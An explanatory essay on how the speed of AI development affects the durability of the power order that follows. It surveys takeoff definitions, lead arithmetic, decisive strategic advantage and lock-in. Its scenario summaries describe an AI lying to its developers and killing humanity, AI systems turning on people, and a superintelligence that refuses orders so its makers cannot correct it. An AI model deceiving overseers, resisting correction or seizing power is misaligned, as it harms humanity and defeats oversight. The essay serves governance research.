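# The speed of AI development and the durability of the order that follows

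## What "faster" and "durable" mean, and the scenarios compared

Artificial intelligence (AI) may change the world as deeply as agriculture or industry did, but researchers disagree about how long the change would take. Some expect AI to go from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it within a year, and others expect economies and governments to absorb it over several decades. Either way, some distribution of power will emerge, along with institutions that uphold it. Whether the speed of the change affects how long this order lasts is a separate question from whether the change is welcome.

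Rapid AI development could plausibly make the order that follows either more or less durable. A government or company that gains overwhelming power within months faces rivals who have had no time to organise, and it may use its new tools to make sure they never do, which would fix the order in place. But a few months is also too short to write rules that people accept, train officials to apply them, or find out which rules fail in practice, and an order that lacks these may break at the first shock. The effect of slow change is also unclear, since a decade gives opponents time to resist but also lets a ruler entrench its power.

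Speed matters here only because some things accelerate more than others. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse at the research group Forethought, argues that if every historical process accelerated equally, history would take the same course, only sooner. But technology can accelerate far more than human thought, conversation or the legislative calendar. If everything around a parliament moves ten times faster, the effect is much like having a tenth of the time to deliberate.

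### Three meanings of "faster"

People who call AI development fast may mean any of three things. The *timeline* is the time from now until a given level of AI arrives. The *takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. *Diffusion* is the spread of AI through workplaces, households and governments. Any of these can be fast while the others are slow. AI might match the best human researchers in 2028 and take another fifteen years to far surpass them, or match them in 2060 and far surpass them within a month. A company might run a vastly superhuman system in its own data centres while most businesses still use older software.

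The timeline determines who is in office and which laws and treaties exist when the takeoff begins. The length of the takeoff determines how much time people have to respond once it is under way. Diffusion affects how many people and organisations gain the new capabilities.

Most of the debate about speed concerns the takeoff. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known classification in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which the online reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* summarises. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. People now commonly call a takeoff fast if it lasts months or less and slow if it lasts many years.

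Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likelier than a slow one. His reasoning starts from an equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort put into making a system smarter, and recalcitrance is how much effort a given improvement takes. As AI improves, it contributes more of the effort itself. After a point Bostrom called the crossover, AI contributes most of the effort, and better AI speeds up the research that improves it further. This feedback loop is an *intelligence explosion*. Its speed depends on recalcitrance. If effort grows in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls, growth is faster than that, and if recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows at a constant rate.

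*Superintelligence 6* argues that the argument is weakest before the crossover. Either progress must already be explosive by then, or the crossover must be close, and neither is obvious. The guide uses Google as an example. If the company made its search engine 10% faster, and its staff spent 0.5% of their working hours on searches, it would save 0.05% of its time. Its next improvement would then come 1.0005 times as fast, and feedback that weak takes a very long time to matter. One of Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance is also out of date. He supposed that a new human-level system might gain a great deal by reading the internet at high speed. A reader of the guide objected that developers would use that resource before reaching human level, which they have since done.

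Whether progress in AI software can sustain itself is an empirical question about returns to research. MacAskill and Moorhouse say it can only if each doubling of research effort yields at least a doubling of performance, many times in a row. Based on estimates across several kinds of software, they put the chance that such a loop would drive accelerating progress at roughly even.

Paul Christiano, a researcher who pioneered the training of AI from human feedback, proposed a definition of takeoff speed that needs no measure of intelligence. He calls a takeoff slow if world output completes a doubling within four years before it begins its first doubling within one year. World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of his debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. That is growth of just under 3% a year, while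 a four-year doubling needs about 19% and a one-year doubling 100%. Even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be faster than any growth in the history of the world economy. Christiano argues for a gradual takeoff but still gives a fast one about a one-in-three chance.

His definition measures abruptness relative to earlier growth. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* looks for past cases in which output doubled over some number of years without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It identifies one between 4000 and 3000 BC and another, less certain, between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. Output estimates for those periods are sparse. The Industrial Revolution does not qualify, because growth had been speeding up for centuries before it.

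Output is still an imperfect guide to the technology. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* argues that AI can improve gradually yet barely show in economic statistics until it is about to transform them. Suppose that AI-driven production starts at 1% of the economy and quadruples every year, while everything else grows at 3%. Total output then begins its first one-year doubling shortly before the end of the third year, a few months before it has completed any four-year doubling. By Christiano's test that is a fast takeoff, even though the AI sector grew at a constant rate. Power can also shift before output does, since a system that finds flaws in an enemy's computers may matter a great deal in war while adding almost nothing to world output.

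### Order, durability and lock-in

An *order* is the distribution of power in a society or in the world, with the institutions and values that uphold it. Its *durability* is how long a particular feature of it lasts. The feature has to be named because some parts of an order last longer than others. The British monarchy, for example, has outlasted the British Empire. A regime can survive the fall of its ruler, and the same families can keep their land after the regime falls. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill focuses on values, which he considers much more important than the survival of any particular person or regime.

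The *hazard rate* is the chance per unit of time that something that has lasted until now will end. At a constant hazard rate *h* per year, the chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−*ht*) and the average lifetime is 1/*h*. A regime with a hazard rate of 1% a year lasts 100 years on average but has only a 37% chance of lasting that long. At any constant rate above zero, the chance of survival approaches zero over time, so an order can last indefinitely only if its hazard rate keeps falling.

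MacAskill describes how that might happen and calls it "lock-in escape velocity". The leaders of a world government secure their power for ten years, use those years to secure the next twenty, use the twenty to secure forty, and so on. Suppose they run a 5% risk of losing power in each period. Because each period is twice as long as the last, the annual risk halves each time, and after ten periods, or 10,230 years, the leaders still have a 60% chance of being in charge. To last forever, they would have to reduce the risk per period as well. Even so, a short period of secure rule can matter far beyond its own length if it comes when the means of entrenchment are improving.

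Durability also depends on whether it is measured in years or in technological change. If AI packs a century of technological change into ten years, an order that survives those ten years has lasted only a short time, but it has come through as much upheaval as one that lasted from 1925 to 2025. The same regime can therefore seem much more or less durable depending on whether its hazard rate is calculated per year or per major invention.

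*Path dependence* means that the later world depends on earlier events that could easily have gone otherwise. Most such effects fade. MacAskill looks for those that last, which he calls persistent path-dependence. To qualify, an effect must have been avoidable, must last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's remaining life, and must change how good one expects the future to be in a predictable direction.

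The stronger and more familiar term is *lock-in*. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman defined it in their report *AGI and Lock-in* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can). A feature of the world is locked in at a certain time if, before then, people had good reason to be unsure how it would turn out in the long run, and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterwards. They call it global value lock-in when the feature is the values of everyone who holds power.

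MacAskill regards this as the best definition available but still finds the word "lock-in" awkward. It suggests a state that nobody can leave, but in many of the cases that worry him, the people in power could change society at any time and never want to. Defining lock-in as a state that persists with high probability does not help much, because a society might be confined to a narrow range of changing states, such as an endless cycle of boom and bust. The outcome also does not have to appear at once. Whether the United States or China dominates after the creation of superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans in every field) might shape the long-run future even if the winner's system of government later changed completely. The definition also does not specify how much uncertainty must disappear, so there is no sharp line between lock-in and ordinary path dependence.

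Lock-in and durability are therefore different properties. An event can lock in a distant outcome even if the order that produced it soon disappears, and an order can last for centuries without locking anything in if each generation could have overturned it but happened not to.

MacAskill argues that the long record of upheaval is compatible with lock-in, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but still comes to rest in one slot. He thinks human affairs have kept changing partly because rulers die, cannot choose their successors' values and cannot foresee new inventions, and that technology may remove each of these limits. A rapid run of inventions would bring the relevant technologies within years or decades of one another, so lock-in could come suddenly. He expects the variance in the value of the future to shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons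 other than human extinction or a takeover by AI. That figure is a personal judgement, not the result of a model.

### Durable and good are independent

None of these terms implies approval. History supplies examples of every combination.

| | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|
| **Long-lived** | Constitutional protection of free speech in the United States, since 1791 | Slavery in the Americas, for more than three centuries |
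| **Short-lived** | Democracy in Germany's Weimar Republic, 1919–1933 | Khmer Rouge rule in Cambodia, 1975–1979 |

A reader who rejects one of these verdicts can substitute another case, and all four cells will still contain an example. So even if speed makes an order more durable, that alone is not a reason for or against speed. Durability makes it more important to get the order right, because a cruel order does more harm the longer it lasts.

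Durability and badness may still go together in particular circumstances. MacAskill thinks that a world dictatorship would be hard to reverse and probably worse than average, because the people most likely to win such a position are more often sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic. This claim about who wins power needs its own evidence, and it does not apply to every lasting arrangement. A constitution that protects open debate and allows its own amendment could last a long time because people can correct it.

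### The scenarios

In *The future of AI*, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, sorts possible futures along two separate axes, the speed of change and the concentration of power. Progress is fast if automated research drives AI toward fully autonomous, general-purpose agents, and gradual if it levels off into narrower tools. Development is centralised if a single actor dominates, and decentralised if several compete. Scenarios by other writers can be sorted the same way.

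*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues published in 2025, is at the fast end and moves steadily toward centralisation. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses its AI systems to speed up its own research. A progress multiplier measures the speedup. At a multiplier of 1.5, the company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI, including the time spent running experiments. The multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027, about 25 once AI surpasses the best human researchers, and about 2,000 at superintelligence, which arrives around the end of 2027.

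Such figures describe relative speed, but faster research also reaches its limits sooner. Kokotajlo and colleagues note that if a line of work had five to ten years of ordinary progress left, a multiplier of 100 would use that up in roughly 18 to 37 days. The pace of 2027 in their story is about their median guess, and they think events could plausibly run up to five times slower or faster. Going from a competent automated engineer to a system that beats all humans at everything takes a year in the story, so their range is about ten weeks to five years.

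The story splits when researchers discover that OpenBrain's AI has been lying to them, while a Chinese rival trails by only a few months. In the "race" ending, the company keeps developing the AI, and the US government deploys it throughout the armed forces and administration. The AI directs a rapid build-up of robots, then kills humanity with a biological weapon and colonises space. In the "slowdown" ending, the government pools computing power and brings in outside researchers, who switch to a design whose reasoning they can monitor. They build a superintelligence that obeys a small committee of company leaders and officials. The committee mostly uses its power well, and it makes a deal with China's AI, which is also superintelligent and has its own aims. *AI 2027* presents both endings as attempts at accurate prediction and recommends neither.

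*AI 2027* compares two fast takeoffs, since its slowdown ending delays superintelligence by months. The two endings differ in who rules and for whose benefit, and each leaves an order that looks very durable. Rodriguez and Cox summarize the endings as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. They also describe the *AI 2027* team's 2026 sequel, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which a verified agreement between the United States and China postpones superintelligence to 2040.

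MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a somewhat longer transition, in which a hundred years of technological progress take less than ten. They ask the reader to imagine the century from 1925 to 2025 compressed in the same way. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. Some thirty newly independent states write their constitutions within a year. The United Nations, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, NATO and the forerunner of the European Union all form in under eight months. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to reply to Khrushchev. People would not speed up along with their machines, so MacAskill and Moorhouse also offer a second version, in which the century unfolds at its normal pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

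MacAskill and Moorhouse base their case that something like this will happen on growth rates. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. They estimate that in early 2025 the research effort AI systems could supply was growing at least 25-fold a year, through better algorithms and more computing power. Once the AI contribution rivals the human one, the total grows at close to the AI rate. New ideas become harder to find as a field matures, and researchers who work in parallel duplicate one another's efforts. Allowing for both, they calculate that a century of progress in a decade would need research effort to rise about 600-fold or more. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. In their conservative case, research effort grows fivefold a year after AI matches human researchers, which amounts to about a ten million-fold increase over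 a decade.

The margin is wide, but it depends on treating thought as a substitute for nearly everything else in research. Adding more minds does not make drug trials or particle accelerators run faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this and reply that mathematics, computing and simulation could supply a century's worth of progress even if other fields lagged. An order's survival depends on which fields advance as well as on the total amount of progress. A century of progress in software and surveillance with little in medicine would put quite different pressures on a government from those of the actual twentieth century. MacAskill and Moorhouse claim that the accelerated decade would pose distinctive problems because human decisions would struggle to keep up. They explicitly do not argue that it would be worse than a century at the usual pace.

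Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect something much slower. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products that use them, and adoption, in which people and organisations change how they work. New methods may appear every few months, but a hospital or a bank must still test the product, settle who is liable for its errors, retrain its staff and reorganise around it. Caution and regulation slow this most where mistakes can kill people. Their precedent is electric power. Factories became much more productive only after their owners had redesigned buildings and production lines around electric motors, decades after electricity became available. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic and social effects of AI to take decades too. They also expect people and organisations to keep control, and a growing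 share of human work to consist of supervising AI.

If they are right, no single actor quickly pulls ahead of the rest, and existing institutions have time to adapt. The inherited order is then more likely to survive in altered form. But power can still become concentrated when diffusion is slow. In "Big AI", one of the CFG scenarios, AI agents still need human oversight, yet a few dominant firms gradually take control of the market. In one of its endings, even governments can no longer challenge these firms.

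CFG wrote two endings for each of its five scenarios, and they show how loosely speed and outcome may be connected. In the darker ending of "Plateau", the slowest scenario, a research collective strips the safeguards from a powerful model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) anyone can download. Uncensored copies spread and nobody can recall them, even though there has been no intelligence explosion. In "Take-off", the fastest scenario, American and Chinese superintelligence is in public use by 2029. In one ending, the AI systems turn on humanity in 2032. In the other, the world agrees that same year to slow down and deliberate before it commits civilisation to any path, which leaves the long-run future partly open. Because scenario writers choose their endings, these cases are evidence only that such combinations are conceivable.

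### Forecasts of the pace

The dispute between these pictures is largely about whether AI can take over AI research. In March 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse reported that the length of the machine-learning tasks that leading models could generally complete was doubling about every seven months. They estimated that if the trend held, AI would within three to six years be able to automate many tasks that take human experts up to a month. But they cautioned that test problems are self-contained and give quick feedback, whereas working researchers have to choose between directions, coordinate with other teams and often wait days for an experiment to finish. An intelligence explosion needs AI that can handle those parts of research too.

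Kokotajlo's team still expects a fast transition. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the team's *Plan A* contrasts its 2040 date with a default in which superintelligence arrives within the next few years. Larsen, a member of the team, told the news site Axios in July that the world was on track for a "really scary status quo". According to Axios' *First look* (2026), he wants to spread development that might otherwise take a single year over perhaps a decade. The few years are a forecast of when superintelligence arrives (the timeline), and the single year is a forecast of how long the takeoff lasts, so one could be right and the other wrong.

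Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus spread their expectations over a much longer period. According to MacAskill, in August 2025 they put the chance of AGI, on one definition, at 77% by 2045 and 90% by 2100. These forecasts cover when AGI will arrive but not how long the takeoff would last, so someone who expects AGI in 2045 could still expect the takeoff to finish within a year.

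## How speed can turn a small lead into dominance

Companies and states that develop AI usually reach a given level of ability weeks or months apart. The faster AI improves, the further the leader advances before the others reach that level. Whether this lead becomes large enough to give the leader control over everyone else depends on how quickly rivals can copy the leader and how much the leader needs from them.

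### The arithmetic of a lead

Suppose that capability doubles every *d* months and that a rival follows the same path *L* months behind. The leader is then ahead by a factor of

2^(*L*/*d*)

The exponent is the number of doublings that fit into the lag.

| Capability doubles every | Rival 3 months behind | Rival 6 months behind | Rival 12 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2× | 1.4× | 2× |
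| 6 months | 1.4× | 2× | 4× |
| 3 months | 2× | 4× | 16× |
| 1 month | 8× | 64× | 4,096× |

Some present-day lags fall within this range. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) measured how long open-weight models, which anyone can download, take to match the scores of the best proprietary models. On December 3, 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The lag also depends on the skill being tested. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Alexander Barry found that the top open-weight model on a hacking index matched the scores that proprietary models had reached six to seven months earlier.

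A lag in days can be converted into a ratio between leader and follower using a doubling time. Researchers often use *effective compute*, the computing power that goes into a model adjusted for the efficiency of its algorithms. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill (2025) put its recent doubling time at about three months. At that pace, a leader 93 days ahead has about twice the follower's effective compute. If the doubling time fell to one month, the same lag would give the leader about eight times as much.

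A large lead in effective compute may give only a modest lead in ability. According to Davidson and colleagues, a jump like the one from OpenAI's GPT-2 to GPT-3, or from GPT-3 to GPT-4, has recently taken about a thousandfold increase in effective compute. Measured logarithmically, a 64-fold lead is about 60% of one such jump.

If growth accelerates, a fixed head start produces a growing lead. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the last. A leader with a six-month head start is 1.4 times as far along as its rival at month 12, twice as far at month 18, 2.8 times at month 21, and almost nine times shortly after month 23.

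Copying and theft shorten rivals' lag behind the leader. If they shorten it in proportion to the doubling time, faster progress doesn't increase the leader's advantage. With a doubling time of a year and a lag of six months, the leader is ahead by a factor of about 1.4, and the factor is the same with a doubling time of 36 days and a lag of 18 days. Much of the disagreement about speed and dominance is therefore about whether rivals' ability to catch up accelerates as much as the leader's research does.

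### Three types of intelligence explosion

How far a leader can get alone depends on what drives the progress. Davidson and colleagues describe three feedback loops, in which AI can write better AI software, design better chips, and, together with robots, build more chip factories. They expect AI to automate software research first, because that work is entirely virtual and the AI companies already have the data. Chip design depends on physical experiments and on knowledge that specialists pass on through apprenticeship, while factory construction needs advanced robots.

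The loops also run at different speeds. Training a new leading model takes about three months. Factories can start printing a new chip design within weeks, but would need around a year to produce as many chips as already exist. A new factory takes years. Because of these delays, Davidson and colleagues think a takeoff of minutes or days is very unlikely, though Bostrom took that possibility seriously in 2014.

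Because the later loops probably add to the earlier ones, they arrive at three types of intelligence explosion.

| Type | Work that AI takes over | Chance that progress accelerates | Who would hold power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | About 50% | Owners of existing AI chips and the best algorithms, most likely in the United States |
| AI technology | AI research and chip research | About 75% | The same owners, with leverage for chip suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands |
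| Full stack | All of that, plus building and running chip factories | About 90% | A much wider group that also includes miners, builders and energy producers, with large roles for China and the Gulf states |

The percentages leave out regulation, war and other human obstacles. They are higher further down the table because each added loop brings more feedback. Doubling the number of robots doubles how many new robots they can build, so the factory loop needs only a little technical improvement to accelerate, provided raw materials do not run short.

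A software explosion concentrates power most. The leader already owns the chips it needs and can improve its algorithms without buying anything, so outsiders have little to withhold. In a full-stack explosion, the leader needs mines, power stations and factories across many countries, whose owners can bargain with it. This spreads power more widely, though not necessarily to better actors. Davidson and colleagues think authoritarian states might do well in a full-stack explosion because they can expand industry quickly and impose high savings rates.

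Each loop also has a ceiling, which limits how long a lead can last. Davidson and colleagues guess that software could improve effective compute about a trillionfold, or roughly 40 doublings, before reaching physical limits. Better chips might add another factor of a million, and more factories on Earth a factor of 100,000. At one doubling a day, the fastest pace they consider conceivable, a leader would use up the software gains in six weeks. A rival 93 days behind with similar chips would reach the same ceiling 93 days later, so the leader's enormous software advantage would last about three months unless the leader used that time to stop the rival.

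### The first project as a world government

A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate everyone else if it chooses. The holder might be too cautious or scrupulous to try, or might try and fail. MacAskill and Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) that the first project to build AGI could gain such an advantage and become a world government in practice, without anyone planning it.

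MacAskill and Hadshar's argument assumes that developers can make an AI system reliably follow the goals they give it. Somebody must still decide whose instructions count when the written rules are unclear or need changing. The obvious choice is the project's governing board, which would then control the AGI and the systems it builds. If an intelligence explosion follows, the board would soon control superintelligence. They suggest that the project could then automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed, sabotage rival projects and claim the resources of space. It alone would decide whether to give power back, for instance by publishing its models.

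They name three conditions that make this outcome more likely:

- AI capabilities improve very fast.
- The rapid progress lasts long enough to produce systems far beyond anyone else's.
- The project can keep going without relying on outsiders.

Speed alone is not enough to turn a small lead into dominance. A burst of progress that soon stalls leaves only a small gap, and a project that depends on foreign chip machinery can lose its supply. A software explosion that continued for many doublings would meet all three conditions.

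The chance of dominance also depends on the type of project. MacAskill and Hadshar consider a private company the least likely to end up ruling, because its government can monitor it and seize it by force. A national project has no government above it, but other countries could threaten war or withhold essential chip components until they got access to the model. A coalition that included the whole chip supply chain would be harder to restrain, since it would have more military power and fewer potential opponents outside it. They want any such coalition to govern under temporary rules, because they expect people to design a better world government after more thought and with AI's help. They consider the scenario plausible enough to plan for but do not give it a probability.

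### Outgrowing everyone else

Dominance need not involve force. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay by Davidson, asks whether the leading country could simply come to produce almost everything. When all economies grow at the same exponential rate, their relative sizes stay fixed. But if AI and robots can do all the work, output can pay for more workers, who produce more output, and the growth rate itself may rise with the size of the economy. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

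*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is the starting output and *k* sets how strongly size raises growth. Take one economy that is twice as large as another and begins by growing at 10% a year, while the smaller one grows at 5%. The larger economy is three times the size of the smaller after five years and 11 times after nine. In the tenth year the equation gives infinite output, so some physical limit has to intervene before then.

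Trade weakens the argument, because smaller economies that trade freely with one another grow like a single large one. Davidson concludes that a country would need more than half of world output to become dominant on its own. The United States has about a quarter, though together with its allies it already has more than half. He notes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and estimates that a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70%.

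No country can make everything it needs, so a halt in trade might temporarily cut output to a third everywhere. Davidson thinks the leading country might accept that if its economy were doubling every few weeks, because growth would soon make up the loss.

Davidson considers copying the most serious obstacle to a leader outgrowing the rest of the world. The leader has to discover each technology, while followers can buy the product and take it apart. OpenAI's announcement of its o1 reasoning model made similar systems much easier to build, even though the company had published little more than a performance graph. AI companies would also earn more if their systems ran German factories as well as American ones, which would put the new robots in Germany. Davidson thinks the leader probably could still outgrow the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its own businesses from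 spreading the technology. A small group that had seized power in a coup or a bloc of allies that wanted to exclude authoritarian rivals might make that effort.

Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, disagreed in the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, arguing that spies, leakers and engineers work at human speed. If a country is advancing a hundred times faster than normal, a competitor that takes a few months to copy a product will have copied something obsolete. Davidson replied that copying is a kind of design work with extra clues, so AI should speed it up just as much. Kokotajlo answered that this holds only if the copier has AI of similar quality.

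Davidson largely accepted that point. He estimated that in an explosion as fast as the one in *AI 2027*, effective compute would double about every nine days and grow about a millionfold in six months. But he expected the followers to obtain equally good AI once software progress levelled off, and thought they might catch up if the build-up of robots and factories still had many years to run. Kokotajlo expected the leader to own more than half of the world's useful productive capital by then. They agreed that such a share would be decisive, but disagreed about whether factories could multiply that quickly.

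Davidson calculates that if a company owned $1 trillion of physical capital and the rest of the world owned $400 trillion, the company's capital would have to double every month to overtake everyone else's in the nine months remaining of its AI monopoly. He at first expected a doubling time of about a year just after AGI. He later judged faster growth more plausible, because a software explosion might deliver much better AI before factory construction began.

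Tobias Sytsma's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, models the contest between a leading and a following bloc. The leader starts 3 to 24 months ahead, and the gaps in AI quality, use and hardware then either shrink or reinforce one another. Across thousands of simulations with widely varying assumptions, the follower caught up in about a fifth of cases. The leader became at least a hundred times richer within 20 years in 39% to 62% of simulations, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded. In 96% of those cases, better AI directly accelerated AI research.

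Sytsma does not offer these shares as forecasts, and they depend heavily on his inputs. He drew the strength of the research feedback uniformly from a range, about five-eighths of which produces an intelligence explosion. The comparison between simulations is more informative. A longer head start made the final gap larger but hardly changed how often the gap widened, which depended on the strength of the feedback. Even a three-month lead could grow without limit if the feedback was strong, and a two-year lead could fade if it was weak.

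### Does slow progress prevent dominance?

The 2026 essay *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* argues that even a well-behaved artificial superintelligence (ASI) built in a democracy would probably produce a dictatorship. On this view, liberal democracy depends on a balance in which nobody can overpower everyone else. Suppose the Pentagon's research agency builds the first superintelligence and the head of the programme decides to seize power. The AI can defeat the army if the president sends it, and nobody can enforce a law that Congress passes in response.

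According to the essay, slow progress might save democracy if, at every step, control of AI is widely distributed and the next generation is not strong enough to overpower all the existing copies of the last one. If capability doubles between generations and thousands of rivals hold the older system, they can probably resist together. If capability rises a millionfold, or if one company holds all the copies, rivals cannot resist. The essay argues that these conditions are unlikely to hold, because the best models need supercomputers and wide distribution makes misuse easier.

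It also describes another possible solution, in which the superintelligence refuses orders that would violate people's liberties. Its makers would then be unable to correct a mistake in its design. Even if this worked, permanently protecting liberal democracy could rule out some better system that nobody has thought of yet.

Slow progress may not prevent one project from gaining a decisive advantage. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, imagined a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He argued that for the past 300 years, a 30-year technological lead would often have been enough to conquer the world. Germany in 1939, transported back to 1910, could probably have defeated every other country combined. At 10 to 100 times the speed, a lead of about four months to three years should be enough. Leads of that length are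 common in technology. For example, the Soviet Union needed four more years to build a bomb, even with spies inside the Manhattan Project. Kokotajlo put the chance that one project would gain a decisive advantage in such a takeoff at 30% or more.

He later withdrew a central step of his argument, explaining in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had confused a lead in time with a lead in ideas. If every project discovers things ten times faster, the leader needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay a year ahead. He compared two projects to cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. If each relies on its own engine, the distance grows and the gap in time stays at three seconds. But if a strong wind supplies 90% of both cars' acceleration, the distance grows only slightly and the gap in time shrinks sharply. The wind stands for published research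 that everyone can use.

In the formula, shared progress shortens *L* along with *d*. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout a slow takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years during the twentieth century. This weakens his original case considerably, but it does not make slow takeoffs safe. The correction depends on most progress being public. He still thought a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. He also pointed out that a company might take over the government through lobbying and manipulation, without having to defeat the state in war.

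Secrecy and concentration can produce dominance even when AI develops at a moderate pace, and open research can prevent it even when development is faster. Speed still raises the risk, because it leaves less time for leaks, antitrust cases and rival investment to have any effect.

### Winning power and keeping it

Critics doubt that a technical lead turns into rule so easily. A reader who commented on *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* noted that dozens of serious developers in hostile jurisdictions are racing at once, which looks more like the start of a messy contest than of a monopoly. People inside a project can also leak, sabotage or defect if their leaders try to seize power illegitimately. The reader added that the United States had overwhelming military superiority in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but could not turn it into stable government.

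The existence of many competitors is weak evidence against one project becoming dominant if progress is fast enough, since dozens of rivals who are all six months behind may be equally helpless. A stronger objection is that people in the leading project could defect, at least while it still needs many of them.

In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), the political scientist Alex Weisiger makes the military case in more detail. Weisiger argues that even a perfect strategist must gamble against an enemy who acts unpredictably. Germany's defeat of France in 1940, for example, depended on a deception that could have ended with the German army encircled. Hackers cannot easily reach computers disconnected from every network, and a country that hides its nuclear weapons well can still retaliate. In Ukraine, each new use of drones has led the other side to develop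 jamming or netting against it.

These are good reasons to doubt that AGI would bring an easy victory over a major power soon after its invention, but they apply less well to a very large lead. The two sides in Ukraine can answer each other because they innovate at similar speeds. A defender whose adaptations came the equivalent of decades of technological progress too late would struggle to do the same. *Liberalism Forever* (Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, 2026) offers a more general reason for optimism, arguing that writers on lock-in underestimate the institutional forces that have carried liberal societies through earlier predicted crises. That record is most reassuring if takeoff is slow enough for elections, courts and markets to respond.

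The wars in Afghanistan and Iraq are mainly evidence about what happens after a victory. Kabul fell within six weeks of the first American air strikes in 2001, and Baghdad within three weeks of the invasion in 2003. Technology made both conquests fast. Weisiger observes that the United States had enough military capacity but still could not impose its preferred form of government. He expects AI-written propaganda to harden nationalist resistance, because people would learn to distrust any message that suited the occupier.

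An economic lead can be equally insecure. Sytsma stresses that even a very large income advantage may not last and does not by itself let a country coerce others. Davidson argues that the first country to reach the physical limits of technology stops growing, and the others eventually catch up. It could keep its position by using its lead to acquire something that rivals cannot copy. His example is the sun's energy, of which less than a billionth reaches the Earth. A country that produced 90% of world output and claimed the same share of the solar system would still hold that share after losing its technological advantage.

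A victor has usually needed other people's help to control a population. The United States relied on Afghan soldiers, police and officials to hold the country, and in 2021 many of them surrendered or fled as the Taliban advanced. A ruler whose AI systems could fight, police and administer would depend far less on such people.

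## How advanced AI could make an order last

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years. They say little about whether anyone would do so. To address the objection that no government has come close to lasting that long, they examine what has brought governments down and ask which of those causes advanced AI could remove.

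### Why governments have fallen

Some regimes fell to foreign powers. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years, when Germany lost the war, and the Aztec Empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies conquered it. Outsiders can also weaken a regime without invading. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Finnveden and colleagues cite, argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier. AI does not by itself remove this cause of collapse. Foreign powers would stop being a threat only if one government ruled the world or became too strong for the others to attack.

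Ageing and death are a second cause of change. A dying ruler hands power to someone who may want different things, and in a democracy each generation brings its own views. AI-driven medical research might stop people from ageing. AI systems don't age, and keeping copies in many places would protect them from accidents and assassination. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind to a computer, or training an AI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

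The evidence on how much ageing matters is mixed. Caplan considers succession by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But the researcher Anders Sandberg estimated that without ageing the average dictator would hold power for about 16 years instead of about 12. Most dictators, except those who are entrenched, lose power to the people around them before old age becomes a problem. In *A very grim portrait* (2023), a Meduza interview about Russia, a scholar of dictatorship explains that coups threaten personal rulers in their unsettled early years, but that after 20 years in office death becomes the main way they leave.

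When an autocrat dies in office, the regime usually survives. In *When Dictators Die*, the political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz studied all 79 autocrats who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012 (Good Authority) and found that these deaths rarely led to a change of regime. They infer that the people around a dead ruler want to keep their privileges and so have a strong incentive to agree on a successor (quoted in ScienceBlog). A cure for ageing would therefore prolong the rule of a few entrenched individuals, and perhaps the ideas they hold, much more than it would prolong regimes.

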